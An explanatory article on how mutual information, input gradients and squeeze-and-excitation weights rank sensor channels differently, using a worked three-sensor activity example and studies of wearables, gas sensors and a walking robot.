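# Which Sensors Does a Classifier Use? Comparing Mutual Information, Input Gradients and Squeeze-and-Excitation Weights

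## Two questions about a sensor: is it informative, and is it used?

A sensor classifier is a program that assigns one label to each window, or stretch, of sensor data. For example, a classifier in a smartwatch detects whether the wearer is walking or sitting, and one in an electronic nose identifies a gas. Most classifiers read several channels, or input streams, such as one axis of an accelerometer or one temperature reading. *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* (2025), a study of human activity recognition (HAR), describes a typical case with ten-second windows, 23 channels from the chest, wrist and ankle, and twelve possible activities.

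People who build or audit such classifiers often want to rank the sensors by importance. Three common scores are mutual information, input gradients and squeeze-and-excitation weights, and they often rank the same sensors differently. This is partly because "importance" covers two questions, whether a sensor carries information about the label and whether a particular trained classifier depends on it.

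### What people decide with a ranking

Saving battery is a common reason to drop a sensor. Sreekumar and Chandra (2026), in *Viveka*, compared datasheet figures for typical smartwatch sensors at about 50 readings a second and found that the gyroscope drew the most current. Switching it off during activities that can be recognised without it would cut the sensing current by roughly 70%. Their system chooses sensors for each activity by scrambling one sensor's readings at a time and ranking the sensors by how far accuracy falls. Sometimes people simply use their judgement. PAMAP2, a public activity dataset, has a thermometer in each of its three motion units, and *A Study on Hyperparameters Configurations for an Efficient Human Activity Recognition System* (2023) left all three out of its experiments.

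A ranking may also help to catch a classifier that works for the wrong reason. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) examines a standard collection of 18,000 recordings from 72 gas sensors in a wind tunnel. The experimenters had recorded the ten gases in batches, often weeks apart, instead of in random order, and the sensors' resting signal slowly drifted over that time. A simple linear classifier could therefore name the gas with 94.3% accuracy from the first tenth of a second of a recording, about twenty seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. The paper counts 17 publications that this might affect. A follow-up, *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker, 2023), reran a brain-inspired odour recogniser on the same recordings and found that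 it identified toluene just as well five seconds before the release as during exposure. The sensor readings before the release could predict the label because they reflected when the recording was made, not which gas was present.

Sensors also fail when they come loose, their batteries run out or their wireless links drop, as Fan, Jindal and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) point out in *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition*. They tested several classifiers on Opportunity, a dataset with 113 channels from 19 body-worn units. They measured macro-F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections and is averaged over activities. When whole units failed, the score of a Transformer (a widely used kind of neural network) fell from 85.5 to 79.9, even though it had been trained with simulated failures. Scattered missing readings lowered the score by only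 1.6 points.

How much a sensor failure reduces accuracy depends on which sensor fails. In the 23-channel classifier, setting the ankle magnetometer to zero cut accuracy from 98.2% to 51.1%, while setting the heart signal to zero had no effect.

### Relevance and reliance

Relevance is how much information a channel carries about the label in the data, regardless of which classifier is trained. Reliance is how much a particular trained classifier's output depends on the channel. The term "reliance" follows Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), who define "model reliance" in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* as a model's expected loss with a variable scrambled, divided by its ordinary expected loss. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss, and 1 means no reliance. They avoid "importance" because researchers had used it both for facts about the world and for facts about a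 prediction model. They also stress that two models with nearly equal accuracy can rely on quite different variables, so a statement about reliance needs to name the model.

A channel can be relevant even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, give a small example with three yes-or-no features, where the label is "yes" if the third feature is on or if the other two are both on. All three features are relevant. But if the learner can only produce rules that join features with "and", its best rule uses the third feature alone and is right 87.5% of the time. Adding either of the other features makes the rule less accurate.

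A classifier can also use features that are uninformative. Kohavi and John ran C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, on an artificial problem with three irrelevant features. Five of the tree's fifteen decision points tested them, and the error rate was 24.3%, compared with 11.1% when only the relevant features were available. The program had found patterns in the training sample that didn't hold in general, and the tree depended on them.

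The same gap exists in language models. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a piece of information from a model's internal activity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores that information.

Because sensors overlap, we need to distinguish strong relevance from weak relevance. Kohavi and John define both through the Bayes classifier, the ideal rule that uses the true probabilities to pick the most probable label. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes the Bayes classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but improves the Bayes classifier when added to some subset of the other features. All other features are irrelevant.

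Their example has five binary features. The fourth is always the opposite of the second, and the fifth is always the opposite of the third. The label is 1 when exactly one of the first two features is 1. The first feature is strongly relevant because no other feature can replace it. The second and fourth are weakly relevant because either can replace the other. The third and fifth are irrelevant. No feature carries any information about the label on its own, not even the first.

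Weak relevance is probably common when a person wears many sensors. *Co-Learning for Missing Arbitrary Modalities in Multi-modal Classification* (2026) reports an activity task with 19 sensor streams in which performance stayed mostly unchanged until five were missing. Some of that resilience may come from training methods designed for missing streams, but no such method can recover information that the remaining streams lack.

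*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a closely related distinction about Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a model's output among its input features. The calculation needs the model's average output when only some features have known values. The rest can be filled in with values that tend to accompany the known ones, or with values that ignore them. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The first method still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with features the model uses, while the second gave it none. Chen and colleagues call the first result true to the data and the second true to the model.

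Chen and colleagues argue that the better ranking depends on the purpose. Loan applicants want to know what would lower a bank model's estimate of their risk, and changes chosen with the ranking that was true to the model lowered it far more. Biologists want to find the genes behind a drug response. Chen and colleagues simulated a response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the ranking that was true to the data recovered more of the 40. The gene result depended partly on the kind of model. They first used a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the others. With an elastic net, which spreads weight across the group, the ranking that was true to the model found more of the genes than it had with the Lasso. So the way a model is trained can affect how well its reliance on a feature indicates the feature's relevance.

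Which question to ask about a sensor depends on the decision being made. If a wrist unit's battery dies, the effect depends on how much the classifier already running on the device relies on that unit. Leaving a sensor out of the next product usually means training a new classifier without it, so the designer needs to know whether the sensor is strongly relevant. The old classifier may rely heavily on a channel that a new one could easily replace. Suspected artefacts are harder to assess, because an artefact does damage only if the classifier relies on it, and high relevance in the collected data is no evidence that the association will hold elsewhere.

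### The three scores

Mutual information is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about the label from knowing a channel's value. Calculating it requires data but no classifier, so it measures relevance. Kohavi and John call such methods filters, and their main objection is that filters don't take into account how the learning algorithm will use the features.

The input gradient is the rate at which the classifier's output changes when a channel's value changes slightly. Researchers often call its size "saliency". It is specific to one trained classifier, so it is relevant to whether that classifier relies on the channel. But it describes the effect of very small changes, and as Madsen and colleagues observe, people usually care about the effect of removing an input or changing it substantially.

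A squeeze-and-excitation (SE) gate is a number between 0 and 1 by which a network multiplies a channel. In the design that *Data Efficient Complex Feature Fusion Network For Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2026) describes, a subnetwork averages each channel and passes the averages through two small layers to get the gates. Reading the gates as a ranking of channels takes no extra computation, and people already read similar learned weights this way. *DBConformer* (2025), which presents a decoder of imagined movements from scalp electrodes, reports the highest weights at three electrodes over the brain's movement area. That fits the anatomy, but it doesn't show what the decoder would do without those electrodes.

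Even methods applied to the same trained classifier can disagree about which sensors matter. In the 23-channel study, setting the ankle magnetometer to zero hurt performance by far the most, yet accelerometers received 89% of the total attribution under Shapley values and integrated gradients, a method related to the input gradient.

### A running example with three sensors

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real sensors, so it is hard to tell which rankings, if any, are wrong. The following example is small enough to work out by hand. A classifier must distinguish two equally likely activities, labeled Y = +1 and Y = −1.

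| Channel | Reading | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | A = Y + N | N is vibration, with mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Vibration reference | B = N + E | E is the reference sensor's own noise, with mean 0 and variance 0.25 |
| Temperature | T = +1 (warm) or −1 (cool) | T equals Y in 90% of collected windows and 50% of windows in use |

N and E are normally distributed, and N, E and the errors of T are independent of one another and of Y. The accelerometer measures the activity plus vibration, while the reference sensor measures the vibration but not the activity.

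The temperature channel matches the label so well only because the experimenters recorded the two activities in different rooms. A thermometer can carry information about movement. *Environmental Sensing by Wearable Device for Indoor Activity and Location Estimation* (2014) found that a wearable's temperature reading falls during walking because of the cooling effect. In the example, the temperature reflects only the room, but the collected data alone would look the same in either case.

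The best classifier for the collected data picks the more probable label given all three readings. This rule is easiest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of +1 to the probability of −1, because the log-odds contributions from pieces of evidence with independent errors add. Log-odds of zero mean that the two labels are equally likely, and a positive value favours +1.

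A warm reading is nine times as likely under Y = +1 as under Y = −1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the temperature channel contributes 2.2T.

The other two channels share the vibration N, so they have to go together. Of B's total variance of 1.25, vibration accounts for 1, which makes 1/1.25 × B = 0.8B the best estimate of N from B. Subtracting the estimate from the accelerometer gives

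A − 0.8B = Y + 0.2N − 0.8E.

The noise that remains has variance 0.04 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2, a fifth of what it was. When a reading x scatters normally around +1 or −1 with variance v, the log-odds are ((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²)/2v, which simplifies to 2x/v. Here that is 2(A − 0.8B)/0.2, or 10A − 8B. Altogether:

log-odds = 10A − 8B + 2.2T.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for a general two-channel problem of this kind. With these variances, its formula gives the same ratio of −0.8 between the weights of B and A.

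In a window with A = 0.3, B = 0.9 and T = +1, the accelerometer reading is positive and the room is warm, both of which favour +1. But the reference sensor indicates strong vibration, and the sum is 3 − 7.2 + 2.2 = −2. The probability of +1 is about 12%, so the classifier outputs −1.

The classifier's accuracy depends on the noise remaining in A − 0.8B, which has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45. When T is correct, the noise must exceed 1.22 in the wrong direction to cause an error, so the classifier is right 99.7% of the time. When T is wrong, 0.78 is enough, and accuracy falls to 95.9%. T is correct in 90% of windows, so overall accuracy is about 99.3%. Temperature can change the decision the other two channels would give only when 10A − 8B lies between −2.2 and 2.2, which happens in about 4% of windows.

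All three channels are strongly relevant in the collected data by Kohavi and John's definition. The best classifier reaches 98.7% without temperature, 93.0% without the vibration reference, and 90.0% without the accelerometer. The vibration reference, B, is independent of the label on its own. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, so B should get no credit under their definition. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) likewise treats credit to such a channel as a fault in a score. The disagreement is over what "important" should mean, but the best classifier loses more than six points without B under either definition.

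In use, temperature matches the label only half the time, so it no longer carries information about the label. The classifier still adds 2.2T to its score for every window, and its accuracy drops to 97.8%. The simpler rule 10A − 8B would have stayed at 98.7%. Including temperature raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points in the collected data, but now lowers it by 0.9.

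## Ranking sensors by mutual information with the label

The definition of mutual information starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at a sensor:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the probability of label y and the sum runs over all labels. Two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of the two has a probability of 90%, the entropy is only 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains after a look at channel X. Mutual information is the difference:

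I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information is zero only if the channel and the label are independent, and it never exceeds the label's entropy, H(Y). Ross (2014) notes in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* that it detects any kind of relationship, whether the label changes a channel's mean, its variance or something subtler.

In the running example, H(Y) is 1 bit. Whatever the temperature reading, one label has a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so temperature carries 0.53 bits. The uncertainty left by the accelerometer depends on its reading. At A = 0.3 the probability of +1 is 65% and 0.94 bits remain, while at A = 2 the probability is 98% and 0.13 bits remain. The average over all readings is 0.51 bits, so the accelerometer carries 0.49 bits. The vibration reference is independent of the label and carries 0 bits.

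Ranking by mutual information therefore puts temperature first, although its link to the label will disappear once the classifier is deployed. The best classifier needs the vibration reference, which this ranking puts last.

### Choosing what represents a channel

A ten-second window sampled 50 times a second has 500 readings per channel, and a few hundred windows are far too few to learn how 500 readings vary jointly with the label. People therefore calculate the mutual information between the label and summaries of the window, such as its mean, variance or band energy (the strength of the signal within a range of frequencies).

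A summary can lose information but can't add any. If S is a summary computed from the window X, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

By the data-processing inequality, a summary of a window can't carry more information about the label than the window itself, because the summary is computed from the window. It can lose nearly all of that information. For example, a gyroscope on a swinging arm turns back and forth, so its mean is close to zero during both walking and sitting, but its variance easily distinguishes the two. Apart from estimation error, a summary's score is a lower limit on the information the channel carries, so a low score for the mean is not evidence against the gyroscope.

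Villemure, Silveira and Marshall (2025), in *Terrain Classification for the Spot Quadrupedal Mobile Robot Using Only Proprioceptive Sensing*, summarized most of a walking robot's internal signals by their energy, the sum of squared deviations from the window's mean. For the signals measuring how far the feet sank into the ground, they used the average because it indicated the terrain better.

If a ranking gives each channel its best score over several summaries, it should use the same list of summaries for every channel, because a channel with ten summaries has more chances of a high score by luck than a channel with two. Any test against chance should also take the best score over that list.

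### Histograms and nearest neighbours

The probabilities are unknown for real sensors, so the score has to be estimated from a sample. The simplest method sorts the channel's values into bins, counts how often each label occurs in each bin, and substitutes the proportions into the definition. Bins can have equal widths or hold equal numbers of windows. For roughly normal data, *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* recommends equal numbers, because equal widths leave the outermost bins almost empty.

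The estimate depends on the number of bins, and there is no simple rule for choosing that number. The estimate is zero with a single bin and rises to the full entropy of the label when there are so many bins that each holds one window. Ross drew samples of 10,000 points from two known distributions with the same label frequencies. Histograms worked best with about 100 points per bin for one distribution and about 600 for the other.

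Ross's own method avoids bins. For each window i, it finds the k-th nearest window with the same label, where "near" means a similar channel value. It then counts m_i, the number of other windows, whatever their label, that are at least as near. If the channel separates the labels well, almost all the neighbours share the label and m_i is close to k. Otherwise m_i is larger. With N windows in total, of which N_i share window i's label (counting i itself), the estimate is

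I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(N_i)⟩ − ⟨ψ(m_i)⟩.

The angle brackets mean averages over all windows, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to ln x − 1/(2x) for large x. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Dividing it by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives bits.

Suppose there are 200 windows, half with each label, and k = 3. A window whose three nearest neighbours all share its label has m = 3 and contributes ψ(200) − ψ(100), which is about 0.70 nats, or 1 bit. If a window's third-nearest neighbour with the same label is only its sixth-nearest overall, then m = 6 and the window contributes −0.13 bits. Ross found that k = 3 worked well in all the tests and that the method was far more accurate than histograms, unless the bins happened to be well chosen.

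Many people use this estimator through scikit-learn, which implements it in *_mutual_info.py*. The implementation defaults to k = 3, scores one channel at a time, and returns values in nats, which need converting before they are compared with values in bits. It also replaces negative estimates with zero. That makes sense for a single channel, since true mutual information can't be negative, but it makes the average score of uninformative channels slightly higher than zero.

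### How much information appears by chance

Histograms have a larger problem of this kind. Even if a channel is independent of the label, the proportions in a finite sample never match exactly, and every mismatch counts as information. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the average excess for r bins, s labels and n independent windows:

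bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats.

With 20 bins, two labels and 200 windows, this is 19/400 = 0.0475 nats, or about 0.07 bits. The vibration reference would get that score on average, although its true score is zero.

The bias also differs across channels. Temperature has only two values, so its bias is 0.004 bits. With 20 bins, the accelerometer has a bias of about 0.07 bits, which would raise its estimate to roughly 0.55 bits and rank it above temperature only because it has more bins.

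Subtracting the formula's value is called the Miller–Madow correction. It works if every combination of bin and label occurs many times. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to neural-network activity with too many cells for the number of samples, and some corrected estimates fell as low as −3.2 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these estimates were clearly wrong, but three more elaborate corrections failed in the same conditions without any visible sign.

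The correction also does not remove random error. With 200 independent windows, the estimate for temperature has a standard error of about 0.07 bits, which is larger than its 0.05-bit lead over the accelerometer, so a new sample could easily reverse their order.

One can test whether a score differs from zero by comparing it with the scores expected by chance. Bâ uses a classical result that, for an independent channel, 2n times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example with 20 bins, one independent channel in twenty would score above 0.11 bits. A permutation test instead derives the chance scores from the data. *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, a psychology study, shuffled the pairing of its two variables 1,000 times, recalculated the mutual information each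 time and used the 95th percentile as the threshold.

Both tests assume that windows are independent, but sensor windows rarely are. Consecutive windows often overlap, a person keeps walking for minutes, and sensors drift. Shuffling the labels one by one destroys this structure, so the shuffled data show much less dependence than unrelated sensors and labels can show by chance. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied an extreme case using distance correlation, a measure of dependence from 0 to 1. They simulated 2,000 pairs of unrelated random walks with 5,000 steps each, and 82% of the pairs had a distance correlation above 0.3. They also proved that as the walks get longer, the probability of a false positive from ordinary shuffling approaches one.

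Using nearest neighbours does not protect against dependence between windows recorded close together, because in a slowly changing signal the three nearest windows with the same label may be the ones recorded just before and after.

Shuffling whole recording sessions fixes this. If each session contains one activity, all its windows keep a common label, and only the assignment of labels to sessions changes. The score for the shuffled data then includes any inflation caused by similar windows within a session. If sessions contain several activities, one can pair the readings of one session with the label sequence of another. *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) describes this method for time series in general. The method requires independent sessions, but it doesn't assume that the signals are steady, and it works with any measure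 of similarity.

Shuffling labels by session shows that there may be much less data than the number of windows suggests. With ten sessions, five for each activity, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. Swapping the two labels everywhere leaves mutual information unchanged, so at most 126 different scores are possible, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With six sessions, three for each activity, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so no channel can pass the usual 5% threshold, even if there are thousands of windows.

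For a single long recording, the labels can instead be shifted in time, with those that fall off the end moved to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) treats this as a permutation test restricted to shifts, which preserve the dependence between neighbouring moments. Shifting is a weaker basis for the test than separate sessions because it assumes the signal behaves similarly throughout the recording.

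None of these tests would remove temperature from the example if every session of one activity took place in the same room. The tests can rule out chance associations, but the one between activity and room is real in the collected data.

### What one-channel scores miss

The vibration reference scores zero because the score considers it alone. Conditional mutual information measures what a channel adds to others:

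I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

The accuracies in the example give a lower limit on how much information B adds to A. The best classifier using A and B is wrong in 1.3% of windows. A yes-or-no label predicted with that error rate has at most 0.10 bits of entropy left, so A and B together carry at least 0.90 bits. A alone carries 0.49 bits, so B adds at least 0.41. Numerical integration gives the exact value, 0.46 bits.

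The same calculation for each channel, given the other two, changes the ranking:

| Channel | Information alone (bits) | Added to the other two (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer (A) | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Vibration reference (B) | 0 | 0.24 |
| Temperature (T) | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Temperature falls from first to last in the ranking because A and B together already determine the label almost completely. The vibration reference overtakes temperature because it cancels noise in the accelerometer.

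The left column suits someone who can afford only one sensor. Someone who has all three and wants to remove one, then train a new classifier, should use the right column. However, weakly relevant channels can score zero in the right column. Two identical accelerometers would both score zero, and removing both for that reason would be a serious mistake.

Conditional information is also much harder to estimate. With histograms, conditioning on A means splitting the windows by A's bins and estimating the information between B and the label within each group. Each group adds its own bias, as *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) derives for an estimate of this kind. With 20 bins for each channel and 200 windows, the formula gives a bias of 20 × 19/400 = 0.95 nats, or 1.4 bits, which is more than the label's entropy. With so few windows per group, neither the formula nor the estimate is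 accurate. Using five bins per channel would reduce the bias to 0.07 bits but capture less detail. Conditioning on each further channel multiplies the number of groups again.

Nearest-neighbour methods can treat the values of several channels as one point in space. In *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed, Discrete and Continuous Data*, Mesner and Shalizi extend these methods to conditional mutual information with mixtures of continuous and discrete variables. The example is such a case, since temperature has two values and the other channels are continuous. But these methods assume that the probability density hardly changes between a point and its neighbours. This becomes less plausible as channels are added, because the same number of windows is spread over a larger space and each point's neighbours are further away.

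### Selecting a set of channels with mRMR

A popular compromise, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), uses only pairs of variables. It starts with the channel that has the most information about the label. At each later step it adds the channel X with the highest score

I(X;Y) − average of I(X;X′) over the channels X′ already chosen.

The subtracted term is the redundancy, and a variant divides by it instead. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) used mRMR in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* to pick a small set of test questions that predicts a language model's score on a full benchmark. Sets chosen for relevance alone tended to predict less well than sets chosen for both relevance and low redundancy, and dividing worked better than subtracting. Avoiding repetition helps when there are hundreds of overlapping questions, and it should also help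 for a suit with dozens of similar accelerometers.

In the running example, mRMR chooses the wrong pair of sensors. It picks temperature first and the accelerometer second. The accelerometer shares 0.28 bits with temperature, because both follow the activity, but it still scores about 0.2, while the vibration reference shares nothing with temperature and scores zero. In the last step, the vibration reference scores −0.35, because on its own it carries no information about the label and it shares 0.70 bits with the accelerometer. Those shared bits come from the vibration, which is why the reference sensor is useful. Someone with room for two sensors would keep temperature and the accelerometer, which together carry 0.74 bits about the label, when the accelerometer and the vibration reference would carry 0.95.

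A joint criterion replaces the mRMR score with each candidate's conditional information about the label, given all the channels chosen so far. It correctly credits the vibration reference with 0.24 bits in the third step, but it still selects the wrong pair, because the reference adds no information when temperature is the only channel chosen. Starting with all three channels and removing the least useful one would give the right pair, but the first step would then require the hardest estimate, which involves every channel at once.

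Estimation bias can distort mRMR too. A histogram of two channels with 20 bins each has 400 cells. For 200 windows, the bias formula gives 1.3 bits of spurious redundancy, against 0.07 bits of spurious relevance. The formula is again outside its range, but the imbalance is real, and the redundancy term, which mRMR subtracts, could easily outweigh the relevance term. Using fewer bins or a nearest-neighbour estimator reduces the problem.

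### Terrain under a walking robot

The study by Villemure and colleagues carries out a complete selection of this kind and reports what happened when conditions changed. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, provides over 144 signals about the motion of its body, joints and feet. The researchers wanted to tell concrete, grass and rocks apart using only these signals. They walked the robot at 1 metre per second over one site per terrain and collected about 30 seconds of data at each for training and validation.

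They then selected 22 features with a version of mRMR that doesn't use mutual information. It measures relevance with the F-statistic, which compares the differences between class averages with the scatter within classes, and redundancy with ordinary correlation. Both are easier to estimate than mutual information, but the F-statistic misses any relationship with the label that leaves the class averages unchanged. Principal component analysis, which combines correlated features into a few new ones, reduced the 22 features to three. A simple classifier gave each window the most common label among its five nearest training windows.

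On data from the same sites on another day, the classifier was right 97% of the time at the training speed and 94% at half that speed. In live tests with a person steering, its accuracy was 87% at the normal speed setting and 75% at the slow one, and it did poorly at the fast one. Villemure and colleagues attribute the errors at other speeds to the energy features, because a robot's speed affects how much its signals vary.

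The live tests also involved turns and uneven speed, so speed doesn't explain the whole drop from 97%. But the comparison between the two settings fits their explanation. No relevance score could have revealed this in advance, because all the training data came from one speed. A feature that reflects terrain at any speed would have looked the same as one that reflects it only at 1 metre per second. The data for each terrain also came from a single site, so anything peculiar to that site would have counted as relevant too. On a new site with all three terrains, average accuracy was 86% at the training speed.

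### Comparing a channel's predictions with the full model's

Some researchers calculate mutual information with a model's predictions instead of the true labels. *BTW* (Hou, Wang and Wang, 2025) trains a separate model on each modality (a type of input, such as text, sound or heart recordings) and another on all modalities together. It then calculates the mutual information between each single-modality model's predictions and the full model's across the dataset. It uses this result, along with a second measure for individual cases, to weight the modalities in further training.

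Although this score involves a trained model, it measures agreement rather than reliance, and two models can agree without using the same inputs. In the running example, a classifier with only temperature predicts +1 when the room is warm. Its predictions share 0.53 bits with those of the best three-channel classifier. They also share 0.50 bits with the predictions of the rule 10A − 8B, which doesn't use temperature. The temperature classifier and this rule usually agree because both are usually right. The vibration reference scores zero because a classifier with only that channel can do no better than guess, yet the three-channel classifier gives it a weight of −8.

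The score is therefore closer to relevance, with the full model's predictions used in place of the label. Weaknesses in the single-modality models also affect it. Hou and colleagues tested the mutual-information weights on hospital records in which a quarter of the stays included a chest X-ray and about half included a heart recording. Adding them lowered macro-F1 from 39.7 to 35.5. The weights were higher for modalities that were always present, regardless of how informative they were. Wearable sensors that often drop out could cause the same problem.

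## Ranking sensors by the classifier's input gradients

An input gradient is the derivative of one of the trained classifier's outputs with respect to one reading. Neural-network software already calculates such derivatives during training, and a single backward pass through the network gives the derivative for every reading in a window. With n windows of K time steps each, the score of channel c is

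G(c) = (1/nK) Σ |∂F/∂x(c,t)|,

where F is the chosen output, x(c,t) is the channel's reading at time t, and the sum runs over all windows and time steps.

In the running example, each channel has one reading per window. If F is the log-odds, 10A − 8B + 2.2T, the derivatives are 10, −8 and 2.2 in every window, so the accelerometer scores 10, the vibration reference 8 and temperature 2.2. Mutual information ranked temperature first and the vibration reference last. Ranking the channels by how much accuracy the best classifier loses without each one gives the same order as the gradients.

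This agreement depends on several choices that the formula leaves open, and some of them can reverse the ranking.

### Units and sampling rates

Measuring acceleration in milli-g instead of g makes the accelerometer's readings 1,000 times larger. A classifier adapted to the new unit makes the same predictions with a weight of 0.01 instead of 10, so the accelerometer drops from first to last in the gradient ranking.

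Multiplying each score by the channel's standard deviation fixes this, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. The standard deviations in the example are 1.41, 1.12 and 1, so the scaled scores are 14.1, 8.9 and 2.2 in any units. Many pipelines standardise the channels before the network. A gradient with respect to the standardised reading already includes the standard deviation, so multiplying again would count it twice.

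Sampling rates also affect the ranking. Suppose the accelerometer and the vibration reference each deliver 500 readings per window, and the classifier uses their averages. Changing one reading by 1 moves the average by only 1/500, so the derivatives are 0.02 and 0.016. A thermometer read once per window still has a derivative of 2.2, so it ranks first. Summing the derivatives over time steps instead of averaging them restores 10, 8 and 2.2.

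### Signs, and channels with two values

Averaging the derivatives without taking absolute values lets opposite effects cancel. For example, a classifier that detects shaking may respond to the size of a reading regardless of its direction. Its derivative is +1 for positive readings and −1 for negative ones, so the signed average is close to zero even if this is the only channel the classifier uses, while the average of the absolute values is 1. But taking absolute values also stops random fluctuations from cancelling, so a channel that the network hardly uses can still get a clearly positive score.

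Temperature has only two values in the example, so a small change in it has no physical meaning. The training data also give no information about how the classifier should behave between the two values. One classifier might contain the term 2.2T and another 2.2 × tanh(10T), an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at −1 and +1. Both make almost the same predictions in every possible window, but the gradient score for temperature is 2.2 in the first and almost zero in the second. For a binary channel, it is better to calculate the output with each value and take the difference, which is 4.4 for both classifiers.

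Continuous channels that always move together cause a similar problem. If two accelerometers A and A′ always give identical readings, a classifier can replace 10A with 1,010A − 1,000A′ without changing any prediction. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests a similar case with small forecasting models, where one reading is always a fixed multiple of another. Two models make identical forecasts as long as that relation holds, but the gradient score of the first reading is 0 for one model and 0.25 for the other.

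The paper counts this as a failure because the two models behave identically on all real data. That is reasonable for describing a classifier while its sensors work. But if one of two matching sensors breaks, their readings stop matching and the two models give different outputs, and the gradient is informative about that situation.

### Probability, class score or log-odds

A neural network usually computes one score per class, f₁, f₂ and so on, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

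pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Published methods differ in which quantity they use as the classifier's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of scoring methods, treats the logit as the standard case. *TIMING* (2025) presents a method for time series that uses the probability of the predicted class.

With two classes, the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of the log-odds times p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the log-odds are 0, but only about 0.00005 when they are 10. About two thirds of the example's windows have log-odds above 10 or below −10, so they contribute very little to the average. The 7% of windows with log-odds between −5 and 5 contribute roughly 95% of it.

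The ranking stays the same in the example because the factor shrinks all three gradients equally. It can change if a classifier uses different channels in easy and hard windows. Suppose that in 95% of windows the log-odds are 10 and the log-odds gradients of two channels are 10 and 1, while in the other 5% the log-odds are 0 and the gradients are 1 and 5. If the output is the log-odds, the first channel has the larger average gradient, 9.55 compared with 1.2. If the output is the probability, the second channel does, 0.063 compared with 0.013. The probability score may suit someone who cares about the windows where a small disturbance could change the decision.

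Logit gradients don't have this factor, but they have a more serious problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g of the inputs to every logit leaves all predictions unchanged, because exp(g) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But this adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient, and g can be any differentiable function.

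For example, the three-sensor classifier could have these two logits:

f₊ = 5A − 4B + 1.1T and f₋ = −5A + 4B − 1.1T.

Their difference is the usual log-odds. Adding g = −5A + 4B to both gives

f₊ = 1.1T and f₋ = −10A + 8B − 1.1T.

The difference is still 10A − 8B + 2.2T, so every probability stays the same. But the gradients of f₊ are now 0, 0 and 1.1, as if the classifier used only temperature.

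*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on a large image classifier. Deliberately altering the network badly distorted heatmaps based on logits but did not change those based on probabilities.

In most networks, which nobody has tampered with, logit gradients usually look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also reflect how the inputs of each class are distributed. They trained one image classifier to weaken this link. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for ordinary training, but its gradients were worse at finding pixels that could be replaced without harm. They conclude that logit gradients partly describe the distribution of the data and recommend against using them to interpret a classifier's decisions.

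The difference between two logits avoids the problem because g cancels. So does the logarithm of a probability, but its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which also almost vanishes in confident windows. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise from training can then dominate. With more than two classes, a good choice is the log-odds of the predicted class i against all the others:

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = fᵢ − ln Σ exp(fⱼ), with the sum over all j other than i.

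Adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the log-odds of the predicted class, and the log-odds keep growing even when the classifier is already confident. Their gradient compares the predicted class mainly with the classes with the next-highest logits.

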